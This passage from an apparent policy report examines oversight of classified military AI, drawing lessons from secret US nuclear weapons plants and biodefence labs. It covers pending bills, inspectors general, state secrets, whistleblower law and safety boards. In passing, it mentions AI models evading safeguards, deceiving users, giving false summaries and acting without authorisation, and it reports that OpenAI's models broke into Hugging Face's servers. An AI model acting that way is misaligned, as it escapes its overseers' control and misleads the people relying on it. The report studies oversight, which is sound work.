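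The public would not see the assessments themselves, because the bill exempts them from freedom of information requests (PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026)). House leaders sent it to the committees on energy and commerce and on science (LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026)), neither of which oversees the Pentagon or the NSA. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Transformer reports that the new version sets no binding federal safety standards.

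The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December (Targeted News Service), would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Its effect on defence would depend partly on whether supplying a model to a military customer counts as a release. If it does, the Commerce Department could block a model that the Pentagon wants, and the Pentagon would probably seek an exemption.

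The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Evaluators with clearances could examine a model's classified uses, which a private auditor normally cannot do, but the final bill would have to give them that authority explicitly.

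Five other senators introduced military AI bills in May and June 2026, ahead of the annual defence authorisation bill, according to Just Security. One bill, from the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), lists incidents to be reported to the Pentagon, such as a model evading safeguards, deceiving people or acting without authorisation. These reports would help the Pentagon learn about faults in the models it buys.

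Bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

### Inspectors general and the Pentagon's test office

The Pentagon and the NSA each have an inspector general, who investigates the agency from inside with cleared staff and broad rights to documents. Unlike Anthropic, the Pentagon's inspector general could examine the Maven logs for the strike on the school in Minab. Inspectors can also begin an inspection without a complaint, although they have to choose among thousands of programmes.

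The defence secretary may stop the Pentagon's inspector general from investigating intelligence or operational plans if the secretary judges this necessary for national security. The inspector general must then tell Congress within 30 days. A president can also remove inspectors general. President Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025, including the Pentagon's, Robert Storch. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful because Trump had not given Congress the required notice, but did not reinstate the inspectors.

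Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it distrusted the armed services' tests of their own weapons. The office checks whether equipment works in realistic conditions, reports to Congress, and publishes an unclassified summary each year. A major weapon may not enter full production until the office has reported on its tests.

In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office from 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support. He argued that it duplicated work done elsewhere in the Pentagon, and expected to save more than $300 million a year. But an independent check is meant to duplicate some work, and a smaller office will find it harder to keep the specialists needed to test AI. The rule on full production may not cover the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with AI developers, because it applies to major programmes and each agreement was worth at most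 $200 million. The director can choose to oversee smaller programmes, but now has about half the staff to do it.

NSPM-11 relies heavily on such internal checks. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz both say Congress has a role in reinforcing them. Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, wants Congress to write the memorandum's main requirements into law and pay for independent evaluation. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, supports holding commanders responsible but warns that this works only if the people enforcing the rules respect institutional checks. The dismissal of the inspectors and the cuts to the test office are good reasons to share his concern.

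### Disclosure suits

Someone whose freedom of information request fails can sue, as Protect Democracy did over the framework for testing models. The judge may read the withheld document privately and order its release. But in national security cases, judges usually accept an agency's sworn explanation of the harm that disclosure would cause.

A 1959 statute lets the NSA withhold even unclassified information about its activities, a power most agencies lack. After hackers attacked Google in 2010, the privacy group EPIC asked the NSA for its communications with the company. The NSA refused to confirm or deny that it had any, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2012. The agency could give the same answer to a researcher who asked whether it had judged a particular AI model to be over the threshold.

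Agencies can also withhold commercial information that a firm keeps private and gives to the government under an assurance of privacy. Since the Supreme Court's 2019 decision in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader*, they have not had to show that release would cause substantial competitive harm. A developer's own test results could well qualify, even without a defence label.

### The state secrets privilege

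Lawsuits over injuries or contracts can produce evidence that no disclosure request would, as Anthropic's suit against the Pentagon did. But the government can keep evidence out of any civil case by claiming it is a state secret.

The leading case began in October 1948, when a B-29 bomber testing secret electronic equipment caught fire and crashed near Waycross, Georgia, killing nine people. The widows of three civilian engineers killed in the crash sued and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The government refused to show it even to the trial judge, who ruled for the widows. An appeals court agreed.

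In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court reversed the decision by six votes to three. It held that the head of the responsible department must formally claim the privilege after personally considering the matter. A judge must then decide whether there is a "reasonable danger" that the evidence would expose military secrets, but should not insist on reading the document if the circumstances already show that danger. The Court upheld the claim without reading the accident report, and the widows settled for less than the trial judge had awarded.

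The Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s, and a daughter of one of the engineers obtained a copy in 2000. It described an engine fire, a failure to fit heat shields that the Air Force had ordered for the aircraft, and a failure to brief the civilians properly on emergency procedures. It contained no technical details of the secret equipment.

The families asked the courts to reopen the case, arguing that the government had deceived the Supreme Court. An appeals court refused in 2005. The report named the electronics squadron and gave the altitude the mission required, and the court said the government could reasonably have thought such details sensitive during the Cold War. Even if that is right, a judge who had read the report in 1950 could have removed those details and given the widows the facts about the heat shields. The case is strong evidence that judges should read disputed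 documents, though we can't tell from one report how often officials abuse the privilege.

The state secrets privilege can also protect contractors. In 2010 a federal appeals court voted six to five to dismiss a suit against Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary accused of arranging flights for the CIA's secret transfers of prisoners. The government had intervened to claim that the case would expose state secrets. If a faulty military AI model injured an American and the victim's family sued the developer, the government could make the same claim. The developer could not waive the privilege to use the protected records in its own defence, because the privilege belongs to the government.

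### Channels for whistleblowers

An employee's legal options depend on the employer and on whether the information is classified:

- At a frontier developer in California, SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel.
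- At a defence contractor, federal law protects employees who report a substantial danger to public safety, or a breach of law related to the contract, to Congress, an inspector general, the GAO or certain other officials. Intelligence agencies and their contractors have separate rules.
- In an intelligence agency, employees and contractors may take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The agency's head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees.

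None of these laws permits giving classified information to a journalist or an uncleared safety researcher. SB 53 does not protect even disclosures of unclassified information to the press, although other laws might.

The intelligence channel broke down in 2019, after an employee complained about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress on the Justice Department's advice. The committees knew to ask for it only because the inspector general had told them it existed, and they received it only after the dispute had become public.

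Reprisals are also harder to challenge when a job requires a security clearance. The law forbids agencies to revoke a clearance as punishment for a lawful disclosure, but since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) courts have generally declined to review the merits of clearance decisions. The employee has to appeal mainly within the executive branch and may be unable to work in the meantime. By contrast, a safety engineer at a commercial developer who suffers retaliation under SB 53 can sue in an ordinary court. Once the engineer shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

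### Which powers depend on an alarm

Some oversight happens on a schedule and does not require a whistleblower. Developers publish frameworks, the Pentagon reports on its special access programmes, its test office examines major weapons, and Congress votes on budgets every year. But the developer or agency under scrutiny supplies most of the information.

Other powers are of little use until someone suspects a particular fault. A state attorney general cannot penalise a developer for hiding an incident until someone reveals it. The GAO mostly works on requests from Congress, an injured person needs some evidence before suing, and anyone filing a freedom of information request has to describe the records they want. Inspectors general can begin on their own initiative, but a tip helps them know where to look.

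A customer, researcher or victim can be the first to warn of a problem with a commercial model, but on a classified network the first warning usually has to come from a cleared user, a technician or a contractor's employee. That person may take classified evidence to an inspector general, but not to California's attorney general, the only official who can sue for penalties under SB 53.

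## Safety oversight of secret nuclear weapons work

For most of the Cold War, the American government made nuclear weapons under self-regulation, meaning that the body running the work also set and enforced its safety rules. Almost everyone who could have warned of a fault inside the plants needed a security clearance to enter them. Much of the record is now public, so we can compare what officials knew with what they told people living nearby.

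### Information that is secret from the start

Congress made nuclear weapons information secret in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a category called "restricted data". Congress revised the category in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. It now covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of plutonium and enriched uranium; and the use of those materials to generate energy. The only exceptions are data that the government has declassified or removed from the category.

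Restricted data is secret from the moment it exists until an official releases it, whereas other information becomes classified only when an official decides to classify it. The government interprets restricted data to include even ideas that a private citizen works out from public sources. In 1979 the Justice Department relied on this interpretation to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. A judge blocked the article, but the government dropped the case six months later, after other publications had printed similar information. No higher court decided whether Congress may make a private person's ideas secret.

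Secrecy by default affected safety as well as bomb designs. Any figure that might reveal how much material a plant made was secret until someone reviewed it. Officials risked punishment for releasing such a figure by mistake but very little for leaving it in the files.

### The builder as judge

The 1946 act also set up the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency that took over the wartime bomb project in January 1947. The commission owned the plants, hired companies to run them, set their production targets and decided whether the work was safe. According to a Library of Congress study cited in GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, production took priority over safety because of the urgent need to maintain a nuclear deterrent.

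After 1954 the commission both promoted and licensed private nuclear power stations, and critics of its double role focused on those stations. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave the licensing of civilian reactors to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which does not build weapons. Congress moved the weapons plants to a separate agency, which became part of the Energy Department in 1977, but did not give them an independent regulator. The law still describes the energy secretary as the "operator and regulator" of these plants (quoted in Sosson, 2026, *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*).

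The 1974 settlement is under strain even on the civilian side, where the Energy Department now authorises some pilot reactors itself, without licences from the regulator. Three House members complained in 2025 that the department's staff had "broken the firewall" between the two bodies, according to Nuclear News' *House E&C Democratic members question the DOE* (2025).

### What the neighbours did not know

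At the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, workers in the 1950s and early 1960s used mercury to separate lithium for hydrogen bombs. In May 1983, after a local newspaper asked for the records, the Energy Department disclosed that Y-12 had lost about two million pounds of mercury (roughly 900 tonnes) between 1950 and 1977. Some was in the ground under the buildings, and some had run into a creek that flows through the town. Officials had an internal study of the losses as early as 1977. Southern Changes' *Millions of Pounds of Uranium* points out that the Oak Ridge site drains into the Clinch River, the source of most of the area's water.

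The mercury figures contained a military secret, because a foreign analyst could have used the total to estimate how much lithium Y-12 had produced. But people who fished in the creek needed to know only how much mercury was in the fish.

The plant at Fernald, near Cincinnati, processed uranium for the reactors that made plutonium. Its official name was the Feed Materials Production Center, so some neighbours thought it made animal feed. In late 1984 its managers disclosed that nearly 300 pounds of uranium oxide had escaped through a faulty dust collector. Local people then learned that officials had known since 1981 about uranium in private wells. A later study for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that Fernald had released about 310,000 kilograms of uranium into the air over its lifetime, more than 2,000 times the amount in the leak disclosed in 1984.

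Outsiders detected a problem much earlier at Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that shaped plutonium into the cores of nuclear weapons. After a serious fire there in 1969, Edward Martell, a chemist at a civilian research centre, sampled soil outside the fence and found plutonium. The Atomic Energy Commission confirmed the contamination but attributed it mainly to leaking waste drums, which the public had not known about either. Martell needed no clearance because the wind had carried the plutonium off the site, but he could not see how the plant handled its waste.

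On 6 June 1989 more than 70 agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) raided Rocky Flats to look for evidence of environmental crimes. Three years earlier, an Energy Department official had written in an internal memo that some of the plant's waste facilities were plainly illegal. Rockwell, the company that ran the plant, pleaded guilty in 1992 to ten offences and paid $18.5 million, but prosecutors charged no individuals.

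The Energy Department now estimates its remaining clean-up liability at more than $500 billion, mostly from weapons production. Secrecy did not cause all of that, since making plutonium creates dangerous waste even under outside oversight, and ordinary factories of the 1950s also polluted rivers. But the weapons plants kept releasing mercury and uranium for decades while the people who could have objected did not know the amounts.

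### Secrecy to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits

In January 1994 President Clinton appointed the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments to investigate government-sponsored research from 1944 to 1974. The committee had access to classified archives, and in October 1995 it reported that it had identified about 4,000 experiments. Most used small doses that probably did no harm. In one of the worst, doctors working for the bomb project and its successor injected 18 people with plutonium between 1945 and 1947 to learn how the body excretes it. They told almost none of the patients what the injections contained.

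The committee found that officials had kept some experiments secret without a security reason, to avoid embarrassment and legal claims. In April 1947, Colonel O. G. Haywood of the Atomic Energy Commission told staff to classify papers on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits".

Other secrets had a military purpose. Operators at the Hanford plant in Washington State deliberately released radioactive iodine in December 1949, partly so that the Air Force could practise detecting Soviet plutonium production. People living nearby learned of the release in 1986. The committee recommended that an independent panel review any future secret release into the environment.

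The current US classification order forbids classifying information to hide mistakes or avoid embarrassment, but outsiders who cannot read a withheld document still cannot tell whether there was a good reason to withhold it. The widows in the 1953 state secrets case, United States v. Reynolds, faced this problem when the government withheld the accident report on the plane crash that killed their husbands.

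### Two court cases and a new law

Mercury at the Y-12 plant led to the lawsuit that ended the weapons plants' blanket exemption from hazardous waste law. The Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation (LEAF) and another environmental group sued the Energy Department, and the state of Tennessee joined the suit. The department argued that a 1976 hazardous waste law did not apply to plants operating under the Atomic Energy Act, and warned that complying could expose classified information.

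In April 1984 a federal judge ruled against the Department of Energy in *LEAF v. Hodel*. The waste law does not apply where it is inconsistent with the Atomic Energy Act, but the judge held that this exception does not exempt a whole plant, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Legal Envtl. Assistance Found. v. Hodel* (1984). He also found that Y-12 had discharged pollutants without the permit that water law required. The ruling did not rule out a narrower argument suggested by Department of Justice lawyers, that particular waste rules should not apply if they would force the release of restricted data.

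The Energy Department continued to regulate the radioactive part of its own waste. Rachel's Hazardous Waste News explains that under a later federal rule, the EPA and the states regulate the chemicals in a barrel of mixed waste, while nuclear agencies, including the Energy Department, regulate the radioactivity. Even so, state inspectors now had a reason to enter the plants.

In *Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992), a case about Fernald, the Supreme Court held that the federal government was immune from state fines for past violations. In October 1992, within six months of the ruling, Congress passed the Federal Facility Compliance Act, which lets states fine federal agencies for hazardous waste violations. The act also made the Energy Department write plans for treating its mixed waste and submit them to regulators for approval.

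In an earlier case, *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981), campaigners failed to make the Navy publish a study of the risks of storing nuclear weapons at a new ammunition depot near Pearl Harbor. Whether the Navy planned to store any there was secret, and it would neither confirm nor deny it. The Supreme Court held that if the Navy did plan to store them, it had to consider the environmental effects, but it did not have to publish the study or admit that one existed. The Court said that whether the Navy had obeyed the law was "beyond judicial scrutiny".

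The Navy therefore had a legal duty that no outsider could enforce. At Y-12, by contrast, an inspector could measure the chemicals in a drain without learning how nuclear weapons were made.

### A safety board that can only advise

In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, the only federal agency that independently oversees safety at the weapons plants and related waste sites. The board has five seats, and no party may hold more than three. In 2025 it had about 110 staff overseeing about 100 facilities at ten sites, with inspectors based permanently at five of those sites. Board members and staff with the right clearances can see classified work, and the board has usually published its findings.

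The board sends the energy secretary formal recommendations but cannot fine anyone or shut anything down. The secretary may reject a recommendation but must answer it publicly and in writing. According to GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020), the board can also impose reporting requirements that bind the secretary.

In its most recent recommendation, in January 2024, the board found that Los Alamos National Laboratory, which moves radioactive material by road around its site in the New Mexico mountains, had not analysed what would happen if a vehicle went off a steep cliff. The Energy Department rejected the board's 2019 recommendation about its tritium plant in South Carolina, where a fire after an earthquake could expose workers to radiation. The board could not overrule the energy secretary, so in 2023 it required an annual progress report. It did not receive the report due in April 2026.

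The first big dispute over access began in May 2018, when the Energy Department issued Order 140.1. Officials said the old rules had blurred the line between the department, which owns and regulates the plants, and the board, which advises it. GAO found that the order restricted the board's access to information in ways the law did not allow. The order also conflicted with the board's long-standing access to certain meetings at Pantex, the Texas plant where workers assemble and take apart nuclear weapons.

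Congress sided with the board in December 2019, amending the law so that the secretary may refuse access only to a person who lacks the proper clearance or does not need the access for their duties. The department replaced the order in 2020 and signed a cooperation agreement with the board in 2022.

### The dispute of 2025 and 2026

The board needs three members for a quorum. It has not had its full five members since 2017, and it fell to two in January 2025. *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) reports that the acting chairman's term ended in October 2025, leaving Patricia Lee as the only member. The president chooses the nominees, so the administration that runs the plants can weaken the board by leaving seats empty. In November 2026, the Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026) still listed the lack of nominations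 among the threats to the board's work.

Without a quorum, the board cannot issue formal recommendations or hold hearings. GAO reports that after a year without a quorum, the board can offer essentially only non-binding advice. Its staff continue to carry out inspections, and before leaving, the acting chairman delegated to senior officials the power to require reports.

In July 2025 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2025) told Congress that the Energy Department had not refused any of its requests in the previous six months. A year later the Board (2026) reported eight refusals and called its access problems "the most significant in its history".

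On 10 March 2026, two senior Energy Department officials told field offices to send headquarters any request that might exceed the authority of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, and to withhold drafts of safety rules. They argued that the board only advises, that it has no authority over non-nuclear buildings, and that the law excludes the safety of atomic weapons from its work. In a letter that reprints the instructions, the board replied that the law entitles it to whatever it "considers necessary", and that the sentence right after the weapons exclusion gives it access to the weapons information it needs (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2026).

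The department has a point about buildings that contain nothing nuclear, but its argument about the drafts is weak, because officials made it in 2018 and Congress changed the law in response.

The dispute interrupted the board's review of electrical testers at Pantex. Workers use the testers on nuclear explosives, where a stray current could be very dangerous. The board's staff asked for 33 documents about the testers. After two meetings, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that makes weapons, paused its cooperation while it considered whether the board had jurisdiction. The board told Congress in July that it had been unable to carry out the review.

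Officials justified the eight refusals by saying that a meeting was for their own staff and contractors, that documents were drafts or for internal use, or that material went beyond the board's mission. None of the refusals was based on a missing security clearance. Clearances can solve the problem of secrecy, but they don't give inspectors the power to make a reluctant agency cooperate.

The public also sees less now, because the board has stopped posting its inspectors' weekly and monthly reports while it reviews sensitive documents with the department, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) described the dispute over the Nevada nuclear site as unresolved in late November.

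In August 2026 the department revised 46 of its operating directives and cancelled four under an initiative called Project Velocity, which it presents as a move from following procedures to judging results. A letter released by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) asks the department's inspector general to find out whether contractors drafted any of the changes. During the government shutdown that began in October 2025, the department sent home most of the federal staff who supervise weapons work, while the contractors kept working and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) continued its oversight.

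### The naval reactor programme

The US Navy's reactor programme is the strongest evidence that self-regulation can work in secret. Admiral Hyman Rickover led it from the late 1940s, and the first nuclear submarine, *Nautilus*, sailed under nuclear power in January 1955. The programme designs the reactors, trains the crews, sets the safety rules and inspects the ships. The law that created the safety board excludes the programme from the board's oversight. By its own count, the programme has operated reactors for more than 7,000 reactor-years without an accident that harmed people or the environment.

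Outsiders can partly check that record. The EPA has sampled water and sediment in harbours that nuclear ships use, and advisers to the civilian regulator have reviewed new reactor designs. GAO auditors examined the programme's land sites in 1991 and judged its safety practices adequate. A large radioactive release in a foreign port would also be hard to hide.

The Navy's reactor programme has strong reasons to be careful. Sailors live a short walk from the reactor, so they would be the first to suffer from a mistake. One accident could persuade allies to close their ports to the Navy's nuclear-powered ships. The director normally serves for eight years, long enough to face the consequences of earlier decisions. At Y-12, by contrast, the mercury flowed towards people who had no say in production, and managers could expect to move on before anyone noticed the harm.

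The Soviet navy also regulated its own reactors in secret, with much worse results. A cooling failure on the submarine K-19 in 1961 killed eight sailors within weeks, and an explosion during refuelling at Chazhma Bay in 1985 killed ten people. Soviet sailors lived just as close to their reactors as American sailors did, so exposure to the danger cannot by itself explain the American safety record. Rickover's insistence on technical training and personal responsibility probably mattered a great deal, and another agency cannot reproduce that just by copying the structure of his organisation.

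The American programme has had lapses too. In 2007 the Navy found that sailors on the submarine *Hampton* had skipped checks on the reactor's water and falsified the records. The Navy disclosed the problem and disciplined those responsible, which is some evidence that its internal oversight works.

### How far the comparison with AI computing goes

The closest AI parallel to the old weapons plants would be a model that the government itself commissions, tests and runs on its own isolated campus. This case is still mostly hypothetical. The agency that wanted results from the model would also judge its safety, while the people harmed by a fault might be far away. The NSA has a milder version of this conflict because it both uses and judges frontier models.

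Most AI computing is privately owned, whereas the Atomic Energy Commission owned its plants and, at first, all the fissile material in the country. Private owners of frontier computing could not claim the immunity that protected the Energy Department from Ohio's fines. But private management did not keep the weapons plants safe. Union Carbide ran Y-12, National Lead ran Fernald and Rockwell ran Rocky Flats, all under contract to the government, which often covered their legal costs. An AI developer that sold only to the Pentagon would be in a similar position.

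Civilian use matters at least as much, because anyone can test a commercial model, whereas nobody outside the weapons programme could buy a plutonium core and examine it. If the military uses a close copy of a commercial model, customers and researchers may find a fault that the copy shares. They would learn much less about a model that the military had heavily retrained.

AI also has no equivalent of restricted data, so a developer's discoveries about its own commercial model don't start out secret. If Congress created such a category for dangerous AI capabilities, a university researcher who found one of these capabilities in a public model might need official permission to warn anyone.

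Secret AI work would be harder to check than secret nuclear work in one respect. Martell could take soil samples outside Rocky Flats, and state inspectors could sample the creek at Oak Ridge. A military model that gives its users false summaries leaves no such evidence outside the building. Outsiders would get physical or digital evidence only if the model affected someone else's property, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers.

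AI models also change faster than weapons plants do. The safety board could spend a year reviewing a plant because it would still be there afterwards. A developer may replace a model within months, although the next version can have the same faults. Anyone who wants a similar board for AI would have to plan for how quickly models change, and for a president who leaves the board's seats empty.

The difference between the Tennessee and Hawaii cases also applies to military AI. A cleared inspector could publish how often a model invents facts without revealing anything about its missions, just as an inspector could publish the mercury level in a creek. But a list of the foreign networks the model can break into would have to stay secret, so the public would depend on someone with a clearance to check that the model's operators were using it safely.

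## Safety oversight of military and classified biological research

Unlike American nuclear weapons data, which are secret from the start, federally funded basic research in biology is open unless an agency formally classifies it. This rule comes from the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), usually known as NSDD-189, which covers such research in every science. An agency must decide whether a project needs to be secret before funding it. If the project is left unclassified, the agency may not restrict how scientists carry out or report the work, except where a statute allows.

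President Reagan issued the directive amid concern about Soviet access to American science. A National Academy of Sciences study had found that universities and open publication accounted for little of the technology reaching the Soviet Union. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argued that the directive and its covering memorandum left a loophole. The exception for statutes is wide, since it covers the export control laws.

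NSDD-189 protects the freedom to publish. It doesn't require anyone to check that open research is safe or that secret research is legal.

### The secret projects disclosed in 2001

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids countries to develop germ weapons but lets them work on defences. For about two decades, the American defence programme was fairly open. Then, on 4 September 2001, Miller, Engelberg and Broad (2001), in *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits*, disclosed three secret projects:

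- In Clear Vision, which began in 1997, the CIA had a contractor build and test a model of a Soviet bomblet, a small bomb designed to spread germs. The model had no fuse, and the testers used harmless substitutes for germs.
- In Bacchus, a Pentagon agency built a small germ factory in Nevada from commercially available parts, to see whether terrorists could do the same. It also made only harmless substitutes.
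- In Jefferson, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to reproduce a modified anthrax strain that Russian scientists had reported, and to test the American vaccine against it. It had not yet made the strain.

The convention bans countries from holding germs or toxins of types or in quantities that peaceful or protective purposes cannot justify. It also bans them from developing weapons or equipment "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes". Tucker explains in *Biological Threat Assessment* that critics argued the ban on germs depends on a country's purpose, but the ban on weapons and equipment has no exception for defence. On that reading, Clear Vision broke the treaty even if the CIA only wanted to learn how to protect people.

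The government replied that all three projects were defensive and therefore legal. Brugger reports in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* that Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former general counsel of the US arms control agency, called this a "gross misrepresentation" of the treaty. But James Leonard, who led the US delegation that negotiated the treaty, thought the research "foolish, but not illegal". The treaty's wording allows either view, because it is unclear whether a model bomb without a fuse counts as a weapon.

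The secrecy did more damage than the legal argument. Members of the convention exchange yearly declarations about their defence programmes, and the United States had presented its own declarations as an example to others while leaving these projects out. Tucker thinks the United States would almost certainly have accused Iran of a violation for doing the same work in secret, and a European official told Brugger much the same about other countries in general.

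A few weeks before the disclosure, the Bush administration had rejected a draft protocol to the convention after six years of negotiations. The protocol would have required countries to declare certain defence laboratories and open them to international inspectors. Officials told Miller and colleagues that the need to keep such projects secret was a significant reason for the rejection. A Pentagon spokesperson, Victoria Clarke, said secrecy was "absolutely not" a reason, but also said that the protocol would have made biodefence very hard. The administration also doubted that inspectors would catch a cheat, which was a better argument because a small weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory. Without the protocol, international inspectors could not visit the American sites.

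### How agencies review their own compliance

Clear Vision is an example of how compliance review works. The CIA's own lawyers approved the project because its intent was defensive. The White House learned of it only after it had begun. A White House lawyer then led a joint assessment by several departments, which also found no violation. After the tests ended in 2000, officials argued again about whether the project complied with the treaty, and a State Department official said the treaty barred even a partial model of a germ bomb. They reached no agreement, and the CIA ended the project that year.

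Several departments therefore looked at Clear Vision, and one objected. Bacchus received less scrutiny because the Pentagon did not report it to the White House. According to Tucker, each agency was still responsible for policing its own compliance in 2004. The Pentagon's Compliance Review Group checked projects against the treaty, but it did not answer to the State Department, which leads on interpreting arms control treaties. Tucker feared that agency lawyers would face pressure to find a way to allow projects their agency wanted.

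Outsiders can check little of this. The American declarations, online since about 2010, show which laboratories the government lists and what it says they do. Researchers can compare the lists with budgets, published papers and environmental studies for new buildings. But they cannot tell whether a declaration is complete, and the evidence of a project's purpose is mostly in classified plans. Accounts also differ on whether Congress knew about the change of policy in the 1990s. Tucker writes that agencies did not tell it, while a CIA spokesman said the agency had briefed the appropriate committees.

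Tucker proposed that declarations list every project, including classified ones, and leave out only the technical details. Other countries would then have known that Clear Vision existed without being given a design. He also wanted a review board with members from several departments, but warned that officials in different agencies can collude when everything is secret.

### The anthrax letters

In autumn 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI traced the spores to a flask at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases at Fort Detrick, Maryland. It concluded that Bruce Ivins, the scientist in charge of the flask, had sent the letters alone. Ivins had helped the investigators early on. He died by suicide in July 2008 before prosecutors brought charges, so no court tested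 the evidence.

The FBI had collected more than 1,000 samples of the same strain from laboratories and looked for four genetic markers found in the letters. Eight samples had all four, and the FBI linked each to the flask. It then asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to review the work.

Their committee reported in February 2011 that the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask as the source but did not prove it. The laboratories had chosen and submitted their own samples, so the collection might not have represented everything they held. The committee reviewed only the science, not the FBI's other evidence against Ivins. Late in its work, it also learned that the government had tested samples from an overseas site with an alleged link to terrorists. It asked for a fuller review that would include the classified records.

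The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation also says only that the anthrax "appear[s]" to have come from an American biodefence laboratory. If it did, locks and background checks failed because the Army trusted the attacker. Better records might have helped investigators, but the laboratory's records were poor even years later. In 2009, a stocktake found more than 9,000 vials that were not listed in its database.

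### Live anthrax from Dugway

Congress tightened the rules after the 2001 anthrax letters. A 2002 law requires any laboratory that holds certain dangerous germs or toxins, known as select agents, to register with the Federal Select Agent Program. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a civilian health agency, runs the programme with the Department of Agriculture. The programme inspects military laboratories as well as those at universities and companies.

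Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, where a developer now hopes to build a data centre, was one of the registered sites. The Army produced killed anthrax there for laboratories that develop detectors and other defences. On 22 May 2015 a private company told the CDC that its sample contained live spores.

According to the U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015), Dugway had made 86 batches of anthrax since 2004 and certified every one as dead. When staff retested the 33 batches it still had, using a new CDC procedure, 17 contained live spores. GAO's *Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2018) counts 575 shipments of live anthrax to 194 laboratories and contractors in all 50 states and nine foreign countries. The Army said the low concentrations had posed no risk to public health.

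A laboratory cannot test a whole batch, because the test uses up the material. Suppose it tests 5% of a batch in which 20 live spores are scattered at random. The chance of missing all of them is:

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

A test that found no live spores would therefore be weak evidence that the batch was dead. The Army made the same point in its own defence, and could not establish whether a better test at the time would have found the spores. But it found that staff had manipulated or carelessly produced some of the records behind the certificates, and that managers had played down earlier mishaps in reports to headquarters or blamed them on outsiders.

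Government inspectors missed these problems for more than ten years. They visited every two or three years, usually by appointment, and laboratories tended to cut back their work beforehand. Inspectors read the written procedures and checked the condition of the rooms, but did not examine how Dugway made its product. The company that raised the alarm had no power over Dugway, but it had a sample and a reason to test it.

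The CDC could act once it knew about a safety problem. In August 2015 the Army's investigators found contamination in a Dugway laboratory outside the equipment meant to contain it, and told the CDC. Within days the CDC suspended the site's permission to work with any select agent. *Safety flaws at Army lab led to mistaken shipments of live anthrax* (Burns, 2016) reports that a one-star general and 11 other people faced possible punishment.

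Reform was slower. By March 2018 the Pentagon had carried out 18 of the Army report's 35 recommendations and was working on the rest. GAO warned that the Army still had not fully separated the people who test biological defences from those who develop them. The civilian regulator had a similar weakness. It had referred incidents at various laboratories for possible enforcement, but not two from 2014 at the Department of Health and Human Services, the CDC's parent department (GAO 2016). The same GAO report called federal oversight of high-security laboratories "fragmented and self-policing".

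### The shutdown at Fort Detrick

In May 2018 the plant that sterilised waste from the Army's Fort Detrick laboratory failed, and the laboratory switched to a chemical system to treat its waste water. Army Times (2019) reports that the change required new equipment and working practices throughout the laboratory. The CDC inspected the laboratory that month and several times afterwards.

Emails and inspection reports released by the CDC show how civilian inspectors worked inside a military site. The CDC sent the Army its inspectors' security clearances in advance, to cover a year. Some inspectors took training to enter the most dangerous laboratories. Inspectors also watched video of staff at work and saw someone lean into a room of infected animals several times without breathing protection.

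On the evening of Sunday 2 June 2019, a CDC inspector emailed the laboratory to announce a surprise inspection at nine the next morning. An Army inspector came too. In July the laboratory reported two containment failures, and on 12 July the CDC ordered it to stop work with select agents in the affected areas. On 18 July the CDC suspended the laboratory's registration entirely. The U.S. Army (2020) says the CDC partly lifted the suspension in November and fully restored the registration on 27 March 2020, more than eight months after suspending it.

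Military ownership had not protected the laboratory from a civilian regulator, but the public and Congress learned much less than the inspectors did. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland complained that he had heard of the shutdown from the press rather than the Army, according to Myers (2019). ABC7, a television station, reports that the CDC declined to give its reasons because of national security concerns. The records the CDC later released omit the names of the germs and rooms, but describe the violations in enough detail to show which were serious.

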